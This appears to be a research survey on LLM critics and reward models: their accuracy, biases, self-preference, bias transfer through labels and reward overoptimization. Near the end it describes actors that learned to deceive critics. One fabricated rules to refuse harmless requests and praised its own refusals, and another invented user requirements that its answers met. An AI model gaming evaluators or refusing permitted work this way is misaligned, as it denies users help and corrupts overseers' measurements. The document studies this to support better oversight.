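The first error in a proof may be a minor slip in notation, with a fatal error coming later. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore had experts read 888 model-written proofs to the end and separate fatal errors from those that a small correction would fix. The problems came mostly from university courses and doctoral qualifying exams.

Each critic had to judge whether a proof was valid and explain why. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, then compared the explanation with the experts' notes, and its assessments matched those of human assessors 96.7% of the time. These comparisons make it possible to count correct verdicts that were based on faulty reasoning.

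| Critic | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected with a sound explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.5% | 66.9% | 51.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.2% | 38.7% | 32.0% |

About a quarter of GPT-5.5's correct rejections came with a wrong or incomplete explanation. Given such a critique, the actor would try to repair the wrong part of the proof. Claude Opus 4.8 missed most invalid proofs, but when it rejected one, its explanation was nearly always sound.

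GPT-5.5 has a much higher combined $F_1$ score for verdicts than Claude Opus 4.8, at 76.0 against 54.4. But if 80% of an actor's proofs were valid, the base-rate formula implies that only 46% of GPT-5.5's rejections would be correct, compared with 72% of Claude's. GPT-5.5 is therefore the better choice for catching errors, while Claude is better when a person has to review the objections.

These rates probably understate how well the models judge ordinary proofs. Kong and colleagues selected proofs on which a smaller model's repeated verdicts disagreed, and so left out the easy cases. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) used Olympiad-level proofs without this selection and got higher figures. Gemini 3.1 Pro's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on valid and invalid proofs) was 87.7%, compared with 71.5% in the table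 above.

Naik and colleagues also looked at how critics miss errors in proofs. Sometimes the critic repeats the faulty step in its own analysis and accepts it. In other cases it finds that an argument is missing, fills it in, and approves the proof anyway. One of their prompts makes use of this second tendency by instructing the critic to repair the proof and then reject it if the repair was substantial.

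The critic's accuracy depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. Strict instructions to check every step lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by about 27 points, because it began rejecting valid proofs. It may have done so because a step can look unjustified until a later part of the proof supports it. *GPRM* (2026) addresses this by having the critic judge each step together with the steps that follow, so the critic can't assess any of a solution until the whole solution is written.

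Another remedy is to ask the critic several times. Kong and colleagues run their own trained critic eight times and accept a proof only if it passes every time. If each run independently missed a given error half the time, all eight would miss it only 0.4% of the time. But if each run independently rejected a valid proof 5% of the time, about a third of valid proofs would fail at least once. Naik and colleagues use a milder rule. They call the critic 12 times, using eight different prompts, and accept a proof if it passes at least eight times. On one set of proofs, this raised the balanced accuracy of Qwen3.5-35B from 75.5% to 85.2%.

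Reference answers can be wrong too. FrontierMath is a collection of 350 very hard problems that the research group Epoch AI uses to test models. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of them, and that the corrected set that followed human review a month later recorded errors in 42%. A critic that contradicts the reference answer on such problems may well be right.

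Open-ended writing has no answer key, so researchers compare critics with experts on one criterion at a time. *ProfBench* (2025) does this for reports in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting. Several models that gave a verdict without written reasoning scored between 75 and 78 out of 100. GPT-4.1 scored 79.8 on criteria about extracting information, 74.4 on reasoning and 65.8 on style. The small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite matched GPT-4.1's overall score at about a twentieth of the cost.

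### Does writing a critique first improve the verdict?

A critic that writes before it judges can work through the answer first, whereas a standard reward model reads the answer and immediately outputs a score. In *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) built Critic-RM, a reward model that writes a critique and then uses it to score the answer.

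The researchers used no stronger model: Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct both wrote the training critiques and served as the basis of the reward model. For each answer in a preference pair, it wrote ten critiques, each with a score from 1 to 10. The researchers kept a pair only if the answer labelled as better also had the higher average score. They then had the model either rank the critiques and keep the best two, or summarise them into better ones. Training began with writing critiques and gradually shifted to predicting the preference labels, because reward models tend to overfit if they train on the same labels for long.

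On RewardBench, where a reward model has to identify the better of two answers, the results were as follows.

| Reward model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B as a judge, no extra training | 84.1% |
| Standard reward model | 86.4% |
| SynRM, which reads critiques | 87.3% |
| CLoud, which writes critiques | 87.6% |
| Critic-RM, summarised critiques | 89.6% |
| Critic-RM, ranked critiques | 90.5% |
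| Critic-RM, ranked, average over 32 critiques | 91.0% |

Yu and colleagues report accuracy gains of 3.7% to 7.3%. The upper part of that range comes from the comparison with the 405B judge, which hadn't been trained on the preference data, so it is weak evidence about the effect of critiques. Against the standard reward model, the relative gain is 3.7% to 4.7%, or 3.2 to 4.1 percentage points. The two rival methods gained only about one point from critiques, which suggests that selecting good critiques matters more than having critiques at all. More than half of the ranked version's gain came from questions about safety, where accuracy rose from 83.8% to 94.1%, while accuracy on easy conversations fell slightly.

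Reasoning models take this further by thinking at length before they answer. DeepSeek's 14B reasoning model scored 68.8 on ProcessBench, compared with 49.7 for the ordinary Qwen2.5 model of the same size, though it is also better at solving the problems. Trębacz and colleagues found that their code reviewer caught a large share of known serious bugs even with little computation, and that more thinking mostly reduced its false alarms.

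However, writing a critique first can lead a weak critic to the wrong verdict. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two small actors with GRPO on medical and scientific questions. The critic, either Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or GPT-OSS-20B, checked each answer against a rubric. It wrote a critique before its verdict, after it, or not at all. Across 16 combinations of actor, critic and test, giving the verdict before the critique produced the best actor in 12.

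The advantage of giving the verdict before the critique was clearest with the 3B critic. One actor scored 41.4% on a test of research questions when the verdict came first and 37.1% when the critique did. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak critic's verdict suffers when it follows an inaccurate critique. This can't be the whole explanation, because the verdict-first critic also did better than the one that gave only a verdict, and neither wrote a critique before deciding. Many of the other differences were within a point, about as large as the variation between repeated runs.

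### Does accuracy predict usefulness in training?

McAleese and colleagues never tested whether CriticGPT's reviews led to a better actor, because the experiment would have been too expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs would help. The later RefCritic experiments cast doubt on that assumption, because imitation training made a critic's verdicts much more accurate but barely improved the actor's revisions.

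Zhang and colleagues measured each critic's accuracy by comparing its verdicts with the majority vote of three stronger models. To measure how useful the verdicts were, they trained actors on them and had GPT-OSS-120B grade the results. They also tested two forms of verdict, a true-or-false judgement on each criterion and a rating from 0 to 10.

GPT-OSS-20B was less accurate in all four settings when it gave ratings instead of true-or-false verdicts, but actors trained on its ratings did better in seven of eight comparisons. Most of the gains were around one point or less, and the largest was from 55.7% to 58.9%. The 3B critic was more accurate in most settings when it gave ratings, but actors trained on them did better in only three of eight comparisons.

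Ratings probably help because they produce fewer ties. Two answers that both fail a criterion get the same "false" even if one comes much closer to meeting it, whereas ratings of 2 and 4 distinguish them. Suppose eight answers to a prompt earn six rewards of 0.8, one of 0.6 and one of 0. Then 15 of the 28 pairs are tied, and those pairs give GRPO no signal about which answer is better. Ratings reduced the share of tied pairs in all eight settings. An accuracy score doesn't capture this because it treats each verdict separately.

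A less accurate critic is sometimes also less useful. Checking all the criteria in a single call saves computation, but it made the critics less accurate in 7 of 8 settings and usually produced more ties. It led to a better actor in only 6 of 16 comparisons.

A critic's usefulness also depends on whether it judges finished or unfinished answers. Zhang and colleagues left the actor unchanged and had a critic pick the best of several finished answers. This beat taking a single answer in all 32 settings, by an average of 7.8 points with four answers and 17.2 with forty. They then had the critic score unfinished answers and choose which to continue. Llama-3.1-8B scored 55.1% on science questions without a critic, but only 40.5% when GPT-OSS-20B chose among four continuations at each step and 51.0% when it chose among twenty.

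## Which biases does a critic pass on?

A critic's random mistakes partly cancel out in training, but a consistent bias, such as a preference for longer answers, keeps pushing the actor in the same direction.

Suppose a critic scores pairs of equally good answers, one with bullet points and one without. The difference between its two scores includes a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point and a constant bonus of 0.1 points for the bullet points. The bonus is too small to notice in a single comparison. Averaging over $N$ comparisons reduces the standard deviation of the error to $1/\sqrt{N}$ points but leaves the bonus unchanged. After 100 comparisons the standard deviation is 0.1, the same size as the bonus, and after 10,000 it is 0.01, a tenth of the bonus.

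Some of a critic's errors average out. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a critic repeated the same comparisons between two models and changed about 2.9% of its verdicts from one run to the next, yet the same model won overall in all ten runs. But a consistent preference can pass to the actor through very little data. In *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026), critics flagged repetition most often, and DPO on just 89 of their preference pairs lowered a small actor's repetition score from 0.114 to zero. This preference was useful, but an unwanted one could spread in the same way.

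The actor can pick up a critic's bias only if it controls the feature the critic favors. It can write longer answers or add bullet points, but it can't affect where its answer appears in the critic's prompt. If the order is random, a preference for the first or second answer therefore acts mostly as noise.

### Order, length and style

Researchers measure order bias by asking for each verdict twice, with the answers swapped, and counting how often the critic changes its choice. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found that this bias has almost disappeared from language models released in 2026, but some recent critics still have it. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used pairs of summaries, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave verdicts that depended on the order for 908 pairs. It chose whichever summary came second in 794 of these and whichever came first in only one. But in *Reliability without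 Validity* (2026), Haiku and two larger Anthropic models had an average order bias of only 0.020 on other benchmarks. A critic's order bias evidently depends on the task, so a developer has to measure it on their own task.

Verdicts that change with the order of the responses are unreliable. For the four critics in *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), the first verdict was correct for 60% to 69% of the pairs on which the critic was consistent, but for 47% to 51% of the others, which is about chance. A developer can drop the inconsistent pairs instead of averaging the two orders. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* did this and kept 307 of 382 pairs.

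Length bias is harder to measure, because a longer answer may really be better. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) defines it as a difference in accuracy:

$$\text{length bias} = \text{Acc}(\text{better answer is longer}) - \text{Acc}(\text{better answer is shorter}).$$

*One Bias After Another* (2026) shows that learned reward models can favor either longer or shorter answers. On grade-school mathematics, a reward model based on the older DeBERTa network picked the correct solution 83.7% of the time when it was wordy and 49.5% when it was concise, a 34-point bias toward wordy solutions. One based on Llama 8B picked it 56.2% of the time when it was wordy and 81.2% when it was concise, a 25-point bias toward concise solutions. Cancelling the length signal in the Llama model raised its accuracy on wordy correct solutions to 75.5% and left its accuracy on concise ones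 almost unchanged.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) separates length from quality with two tests. In one, critics compare an answer with an expanded version that is no better, and in the other, they compare a complete answer with a truncated one. Three of five critics preferred the expanded version, with biases of 0.24 to 0.44 on a scale where 0 means no preference. Claude slightly preferred the original, at −0.12. All four chose the complete answer over the truncated one at least 88% of the time, so even the critics that reward padding can tell when an answer is complete.

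Studies disagree about how common length bias still is. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* found it in all five of the 2026 language models it tested. *Reliability without Validity* measured a length bias of less than 0.011 for each of 21 critics, but it used a single prompt format and one set of conversations, and it warns against generalising.

The usual remedy for length bias in evaluation is a length-controlled win rate, which *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes. Researchers fit a regression that predicts the critic's preferences partly from length, then remove the length term. During training, a developer can pair only answers of similar length, so the labels carry little information about length. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* allowed a difference of at most 100 characters.

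Style bias covers features such as tone and formatting. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* found that an answer's sentiment still affected the verdicts of the 2026 language models. To measure a critic's bias toward markdown (headings, bold type and bullet points), researchers can compare how often the critic and people prefer answers that use it. Suppose people prefer them 55% of the time and the critic prefers them 90% of the time. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model trained on the people's choices would give markdown a bonus of 0.2 points, and one trained on the critic's choices would give it 2.2 points. The larger bonus could easily outweigh a real difference in quality. Unless the formatting is part of the task, a developer can convert the answers to plain text before the critic reads them.

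Using several critics helps less against biases they share. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* compared language models with smaller, specialised judges and found that mostly the same prompts made both kinds change their verdicts, with a correlation of 0.95.

### Does a critic favour its own answers?

A critic that picks its own answer over another model's may be biased, or its answer may be better. Recent studies of self-preference have used different methods to separate these explanations and have reached different conclusions.

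Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compared answers of roughly equal quality. They had 20 models answer 100 everyday requests, and two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored the answers out of 10. Two answers counted as equal if their scores differed by at most 0.25. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking both suggested cleaning a showerhead with a bag of vinegar, and their answers scored 9.25 and 9.375.

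Each model then compared its own answers with equally good ones, in both orders. Let $\rho$ be the share of pairs in which it chose its own answer both times. Let $\rho_{\text{null}}$ be the same share when neither answer is its own and the researchers have designated one of them as the target. The bias is

$$\beta = \rho - \rho_{\text{null}}.$$

Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs and the designated answer in 43.4%, a bias of 0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest bias against its own answers, at −0.229. Of the 20 models, eight favoured their own answers, nine were biased against them, and three had a bias close to zero.

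Capability did not predict the bias. Models that wrote better answers were not clearly more or less biased. Yang and colleagues also found that thirteen models could recognise the better of two answers at least 80% of the time when the gap was at least 2.5 points. Of these, six favoured themselves by more than 0.08, four disfavoured themselves by more than 0.08, and three fell in between. DeepSeek-V3.2 had a bias of 0.226, while an earlier version that was just as good at recognising the better answer had a bias of 0.024.

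Yang and colleagues' baseline can't fully remove general preferences, such as one for long answers, though they intended it to. It counts every pair twice, once with each answer as the target, so it equals half the share of pairs on which the model is consistent. A model that prefers long answers and also writes them will still appear to favour itself. The equal scores also depend on the preferences of GPT-5 and Gemini, whose ratings of the same answers had a correlation of only 0.66.

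In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) consider uncertainty as another explanation for apparent self-preference. A model that has answered a hard question wrongly may also be unable to recognise the right answer. When it compares the two answers, it may choose almost at random and so vote for its own wrong answer about half the time. Earlier studies counted those votes as self-preference.

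To correct for this, the researchers replaced the critic's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If $s$ is the probability that the critic votes for the wrong answer over the reference, the corrected bias is

$$s(\text{own wrong answer}) - s(\text{another model's wrong answer}).$$

Across 16 models and nine datasets, the correction removed an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. On MATH500, a set of competition math problems, it removed 98.8%. Qwen2.5-3B's self-preference, for instance, fell from 48.1% to −1.5%.

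On MATH500, slightly negative biases in seven of the eleven models offset the positive biases that remained in others, which lowered that average. Qwen2.5-72B's bias fell from 54.1 points to 20.0, although that estimate rests on only 20 wrong answers. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, a significant bias remained in seven of the eleven models. This remaining bias grew with model size in the Qwen2.5 family, from 2.8 points in the 3B model to 19.3 in the 72B model.

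A critic that has learned a false fact would also vote for its own wrong answer, and might reject a different wrong answer. Such errors probably don't explain the remaining bias, because the overall results were similar when Roytburg and colleagues used only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the critic. They suggest that the critics respond to a style of argument acquired in training. Most of the models in this study date from 2024 or earlier.

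A medical study with much newer models, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), found self-preference in all eight models it tested. The models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model had written each one. The study measured bias as how many places higher each model ranked its own answers than the other seven models did on average. If a model ranked its own answer third and the others gave it an average rank of 4.2, the bias is 1.2 places.

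| Critic | Average rank of its answers | Share of rivals it ranked below its own answer | Bias in places |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.30 | 89.5% | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.37 | 93.7% | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.92 | 73.7% | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.89 | 99.4% | 0.97 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 6.52 | 30.2% | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.62 | 56.8% | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.39 | 59.8% | 0.65 |
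| Qwen3.8-27B | 6.99 | 18.8% | 0.32 |

The average bias was 1.22 places. A simple win rate is misleading, as the third column shows. Claude Opus 5 nearly always ranked its own answers first, but the other critics also ranked its answers best. The two Qwen models usually ranked their own answers low, but still higher than the other critics did.

Removing the grading criteria hardly changed the bias, which was 1.26 places on a sample of 100 questions. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a gain of 1.31 places, so length mattered about as much as authorship. Ansari and colleagues have not finished checking the rankings against those of physicians, so a critic may sometimes have been right about its own answer when the other seven were wrong.

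### What author labels and writing style contribute

Self-preference could arise because a critic recognises its own work or because it likes its own writing style. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed style as a factor by having models choose ready-made sentences instead of writing their own. Ten models each chose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 such sentences, then rated one another's selections on a seven-point scale. The choices were distinctive enough for a simple classifier to identify the model half the time, compared with 10% by chance.

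Seven of the ten models rated their own selections higher than those of other models. Kimi K2.6 gave its own selections an average of 4.88 and the others 3.79, but nearly every other critic also rated Kimi's selections highly. Self-preference fell to 0.003 points after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the severity of the critics, and excluded two critics that gave almost everything the same two scores.

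The average rating was about 4.9 with the label "your own selection" and about 4.5 with the label "another language model". Compared with ratings given without a label, the first label raised scores and the second lowered them. The effect was the same whether or not the label was true.

In the medical study, by contrast, showing the models' names reduced the bias slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places. The difference may be due to wording, since a model may not connect the name "GPT-5.6 Sol" with itself, while "your own" is explicit. A developer can avoid both effects by leaving authorship out of the critic's prompt.

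The four studies control for different things. Ansari and colleagues keep the answer fixed and change the critic, so their measure includes any preference that also shapes the critic's own writing. Roytburg and colleagues keep the critic fixed and change the author of a wrong answer, which removes the effect of uncertainty. Yang and colleagues compare answers that two outside models rate as equal. Chae and colleagues remove the prose, and the bias disappears. Most plausibly, many critics favour their own style of writing, usually without needing to recognise the text as their own. The strength of this preference varies between models and can't be read from a general measure of capability.

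Having a critic judge one quality at a time may reduce its bias. Yang and colleagues had four strongly biased critics choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, with the majority deciding. This lowered their bias by an average of 31.5%. Asking a critic to reason before giving its verdict was less reliable and sometimes increased the bias, both in this study and in the one by Roytburg and colleagues.

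### When self-preference affects training

In training, the critic usually judges only the actor's answers, so it has no answer of its own to favour. If it favoured the actor's writing in general and raised every answer's score by the same amount, this would not matter under GRPO, which subtracts the average score.

A critic's bias toward its own answers matters when those answers are among the ones it compares. This was the case in the UltraFeedback dataset, where GPT-4 was both the critic and one of the models that wrote answers. If GPT-4 overrated its own answers, they were preferred in too many pairs, and models trained on those pairs learned to imitate them.

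If the actor has trained on the critic's text, some of its answers will resemble the critic's writing more than others, and the critic may score those higher. Subtracting the group's mean score in GRPO doesn't remove that difference, so training pulls the actor further towards the critic's style. If the same critic also evaluates the finished actor, the change in style will look like an improvement.

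Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, measured how much a critic favours an actor that learned from its text. They fine-tuned copies of two small models on 30,000 answers written by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3 70B. The three large models then judged contests between the resulting actors. For two critics and the actors trained on their text, the preference leakage score is based on

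$$\frac{W_{\text{own}} - \bar W}{\bar W},$$

where $W_{\text{own}}$ is the win rate that a critic gives its own actor and $\bar W$ is the average of the win rates that the two critics give that actor. If GPT-4o awards its actor 60% of the contests and Gemini awards the same actor 40%, the average is 50% and the result is 20%. The final score is the mean of the results for the two actors.

With Mistral-7B as the actor, the score was 23.6% for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair but −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama, so not every pair showed leakage. Starting with the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, the researchers then varied how closely the critic was related to the model that wrote the training text.

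| Author of the training text | Preference leakage |
|---|---|
| The critic itself | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the critic's text | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Another model in the same series | 8.9% |
| A model from the same company, different series | 2.8% |

The leakage rose with the share of the critic's text in the training data, and there was no threshold below which it disappeared. It was greatest in the smallest actor models, perhaps because they learn surface habits more easily than substance.

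Labels passed on much less bias than text did. Leakage was 5.2% when an actor was trained first on human-written answers and then with DPO on the critic's preference labels. Using a model only as a critic therefore seems less risky than also training the actor to imitate its answers. The comparison covers only one pair of older critics, so the exact ratio may not apply to current models.

Much of the leakage came from style. The critics could not reliably recognize their own actors' answers, but a small classifier trained to identify which of three actors wrote an answer was right 82.4% of the time. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove their style but keep their content, the leakage between GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

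Related models also favour one another outside this setting. In the medical study, models ranked answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than models from other families did, though this average includes each model's ranking of its own answers. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) collected about 1.3 million scores from 12 models, which rated their own and one another's image captions. After adjusting for how generous each critic was and how good each caption writer was, the study found that all 12 favoured their own captions. Models within some families also favoured one another, possibly because they shared training data and components.

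Koyama and colleagues reduced these preferences by combining the scores of several models. This works because the preferences differ between critics, unlike a preference for length, which critics share. Another option is to measure the bias on a separate set of examples and correct the critic's scores for it. Li and colleagues found that this reduced the excess of errors in favour of related actors from 17.8 to 7.3 percentage points, while changing the prompt did not help.

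### Can a critic's traits pass through labels alone?

Models can pick up traits from training data that seems unrelated to those traits, which researchers call subliminal learning. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), small models trained on a larger model's answers to ordinary tasks moved towards the larger model's preferences between demographic groups, even though none of the tasks asked for an opinion. A critic supplies only a verdict on what the actor has written, which carries far less information than the answers used in that experiment.

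Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, tested whether a verdict is enough. Their actor, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote five continuations of a list of numbers. The critic was a second copy of the same model, with an instruction that it loved a certain animal. For each continuation, the researchers calculated how much more probable it was for this critic than for a neutral copy:

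$$\Delta s = \log P_{\text{animal lover}}(y) - \log P_{\text{neutral}}(y).$$

The continuation with the highest $\Delta s$ became the preferred answer, and the one with the lowest became the rejected answer. After DPO on up to 30,000 such pairs, the actor chose the critic's preferred animal more often in multiple-choice questions. For cats, its preference rose by 5.5 points compared with a control, and fell by 7.9 when the researchers swapped the labels. The effect was weakest for pandas. However, subtracting the neutral score isolates the trait, whereas a normal critic's judgment also reflects its other preferences.

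Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, removed that advantage. They used GRPO to train two small actors, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, on lists of numbers or invented words. The reward was the log-probability that the critic assigned to the whole list. Each critic was a version of the actor's starting model that preferred one animal. They paired each run with another whose critic preferred a different animal, so that they could cancel out changes unrelated to animals.

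The critic's preference reached the actor in 18 of 46 settings. To confirm the cause, Kim and Choi scored every list with both critics and split the reward into two parts,

$$r = c + \alpha s,$$

where $c$ is the average of the two scores and $s$ is half their difference. With $\alpha = 1$, this is the normal reward. With $\alpha = 0$, the actor learns only from what the two critics have in common. In the two settings where they tried this, the actor's behaviour changed as much as before, but the animal preference no longer came through. The part that carried it made up only a few per cent of the variation in the reward, which is how a small consistent leaning can survive among much larger influences.

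The effects were small. The critic's animal typically became about 7% more likely, relative to the other animal, than in the matching run. When asked, the actor named a different animal in only two settings. Critics that favored rude or harsh answers also shifted how the Qwen actor described itself, by at most one percentage point in its implied choices.

Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the critic came from the other model family, or when it was a larger model of 8 billion parameters, even one from the actor's own family. Those critics' preferences also showed in their scores, but they favoured different lists, and rewarding those lists did not increase the actor's preference for the animal. This is reassuring for actors that train with a larger critic, but the experiment did not go beyond 8 billion parameters, and its critics scored text by its probability rather than judging its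 quality.

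## What happens when the actor learns to exploit its critic?

A critic is tested on the answers an actor normally writes, but training changes those answers. The actor learns to write more of whatever the critic scores highly, including answers that score well only because of a flaw in the critic. A flaw that affected too few test answers to matter can therefore come to affect most of what the actor writes.

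Suppose an actor writes a certain kind of empty answer once in 1,000 attempts, and the critic always accepts it. A test on 500 answers has a 61% chance of including none of these. But if each training step makes them 2% more frequent, they will make up about 38% of the actor's answers after 300 steps.

### Rising scores and falling quality

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the standard measurement of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They had to judge the quality of a very large number of answers, and human labels were too expensive, so they treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of those labels. They then optimised an actor from the GPT-3 family against each of these smaller models.

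As optimisation went on, the actor's score from the small reward model kept rising. The true reward rose too at first, then peaked and fell. Gao and colleagues describe the curve in terms of $d$, the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the actor and its starting version. When the actor writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks its favourite, the true reward is

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

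where $\alpha$ is the rate of improvement at the start and $\beta$ sets how quickly exploitation cancels it. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, for example, the true reward peaks at 1.0 when the reward model chooses among about 150 answers. By 60,000 answers it has dropped to 0.66. Reinforcement learning produces a similar rise and fall, with $\log d$ in place of the last $d$.

The fall in true reward suggests that the reward model makes larger or more systematic errors on the unusual answers that optimisation favours. Random errors alone would not produce it. If the measured score were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, the true reward would still rise, on average, by half of any gain in the score.

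Larger reward models and more preference labels both raised the true reward the actor could reach. A larger actor didn't exploit the reward model noticeably more than a smaller one, and its true reward peaked at almost the same distance from the starting point.

Gao and colleagues found that the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model was no better a defence than stopping training earlier. With or without the penalty, the true reward depended only on how far the actor had moved from that model, though they warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

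How far an actor can safely move depends on how much preference data the reward model has learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of truth and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. With $M$ comparisons and a permitted divergence of $K$, they found that the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

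$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}.$$

The logarithm appears because the task resembles picking the best of many random draws, where each further improvement requires many more draws. $M$ comparisons can cover at most $2M$ answers, so they support only a limited amount of selection. Collecting ten times as many labels justifies raising $K$ by only about 2.3. The formula closely fitted the results, but the experiments selected or reweighted an existing model's answers and didn't train an actor with reinforcement learning.

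Another common defence is to average the scores of several reward models. According to *CARE* (2026), reward models trained on the same data make some of the same errors on unfamiliar answers, and averaging can't remove those.

### Critics that reason, and the answers that fool them

Liu, Yu and colleagues updated this design by using language models as critics. Their reference evaluator was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, reasoning at length. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce its scores, then used these models as critics. Some critics gave a score immediately, while others learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning and reasoned before scoring. The actors trained against these critics were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B.

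All three actors exploited every critic that scored without reasoning. The actors' scores from these critics approached the maximum of 9, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose and then collapsed. Larger critics raised the peak and delayed the collapse, but even the 14-billion-parameter critic did not prevent it.

Liu and colleagues read the answers of actors trained against the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning critics and found that the actors were deceiving both the critics and gpt-oss-120b. These critics had seemed to solve the problem because the actors' scores from gpt-oss-120b also rose, slowly at first and then much faster after about 700 to 1,000 steps.

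The Llama actor learned to refuse harmless requests. It invented a rule that forbade the request, made its answer appear to end, and then added an assessment praising the refusal. The critic, gpt-oss-120b, treated the invented rule as real and gave the refusals high scores. The researchers inspected more than 100 answers, and the actor used this strategy in all of them.

The deception also worked on an evaluator that played no part in the training. In the creative-writing section of the benchmark Arena-Hard-V2, GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from Gemini 2.0 Flash. It preferred the Llama actor's answers about 90% of the time, a higher score than any ordinary model in the comparison except OpenAI's o3. On the benchmark's harder technical prompts, the actor scored only 39%. A second Llama actor, trained with a reasoning critic that compared answers in pairs, scored 91% on creative writing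 and 86% on the technical prompts. It added invented requirements that its own answer met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as if they came from the user.

The table compares several critics. Agreement with gpt-oss-120b is on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

| Critic | Agreement | Scores from gpt-oss-120b after long training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | collapse |
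| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | collapse |
| 4B, reasoning learned without imitation | 85.1 | collapse |
| 4B, reasoning learned by imitation | 85.9 | high, through deceptive answers |
| 8B, reasoning learned by imitation | 89.3 | high, through deceptive answers |

Agreement on ordinary answers barely predicts what happens in training. The two 4-billion-parameter critics differ by less than a point in agreement, yet they led to opposite results. One plausible explanation is that a critic that imitates gpt-oss-120b's reasoning also learns to make the same mistakes, so an actor that learns to fool the critic can fool gpt-oss-120b as well.

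Liu and colleagues tried several remedies:

- **A drift penalty.** They tested four strengths with the 14B critic that didn't reason, and the actor exploited the critic every time.
- **Rubrics.** Gpt-oss-120b wrote a rubric for each prompt. This made the same critic more accurate but didn't stop the exploitation.
- **Revised instructions.** The evaluation prompt already marked where the answer began and ended and asked for a very low score if the answer was trying to manipulate the result. The researchers added rules aimed at this particular trick, but gpt-oss-120b still fell for it.

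Only the last remedy was tested against the deceptive refusals, so a drift penalty might do better there.

Not all the critics in these experiments were stronger than the actors. The Llama actor learned to deceive by training against a 4B critic with half as many parameters. But its answers also fooled gpt-oss-120b, which is far larger than the actor, and GPT-4.1, which is far more capable. An actor can therefore learn to fool a stronger model without training against it. Both evaluators date from 2025, and the experiment doesn't show whether the same answers would fool newer ones.

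Most of this research relies on a stronger model's scores to detect when the actor is exploiting its critic. If the stronger model's scores fall while the critic's rise, the actor is probably exploiting the critic. The method is weaker when both rise, because the actor may have improved or may have found outputs that both models score too highly.

### Exploiting a rubric

A rubric narrows what the critic has to decide, but the actor can still exploit the critic's mistakes on individual criteria. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions with either a weak critic, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. They used GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 to check the results.

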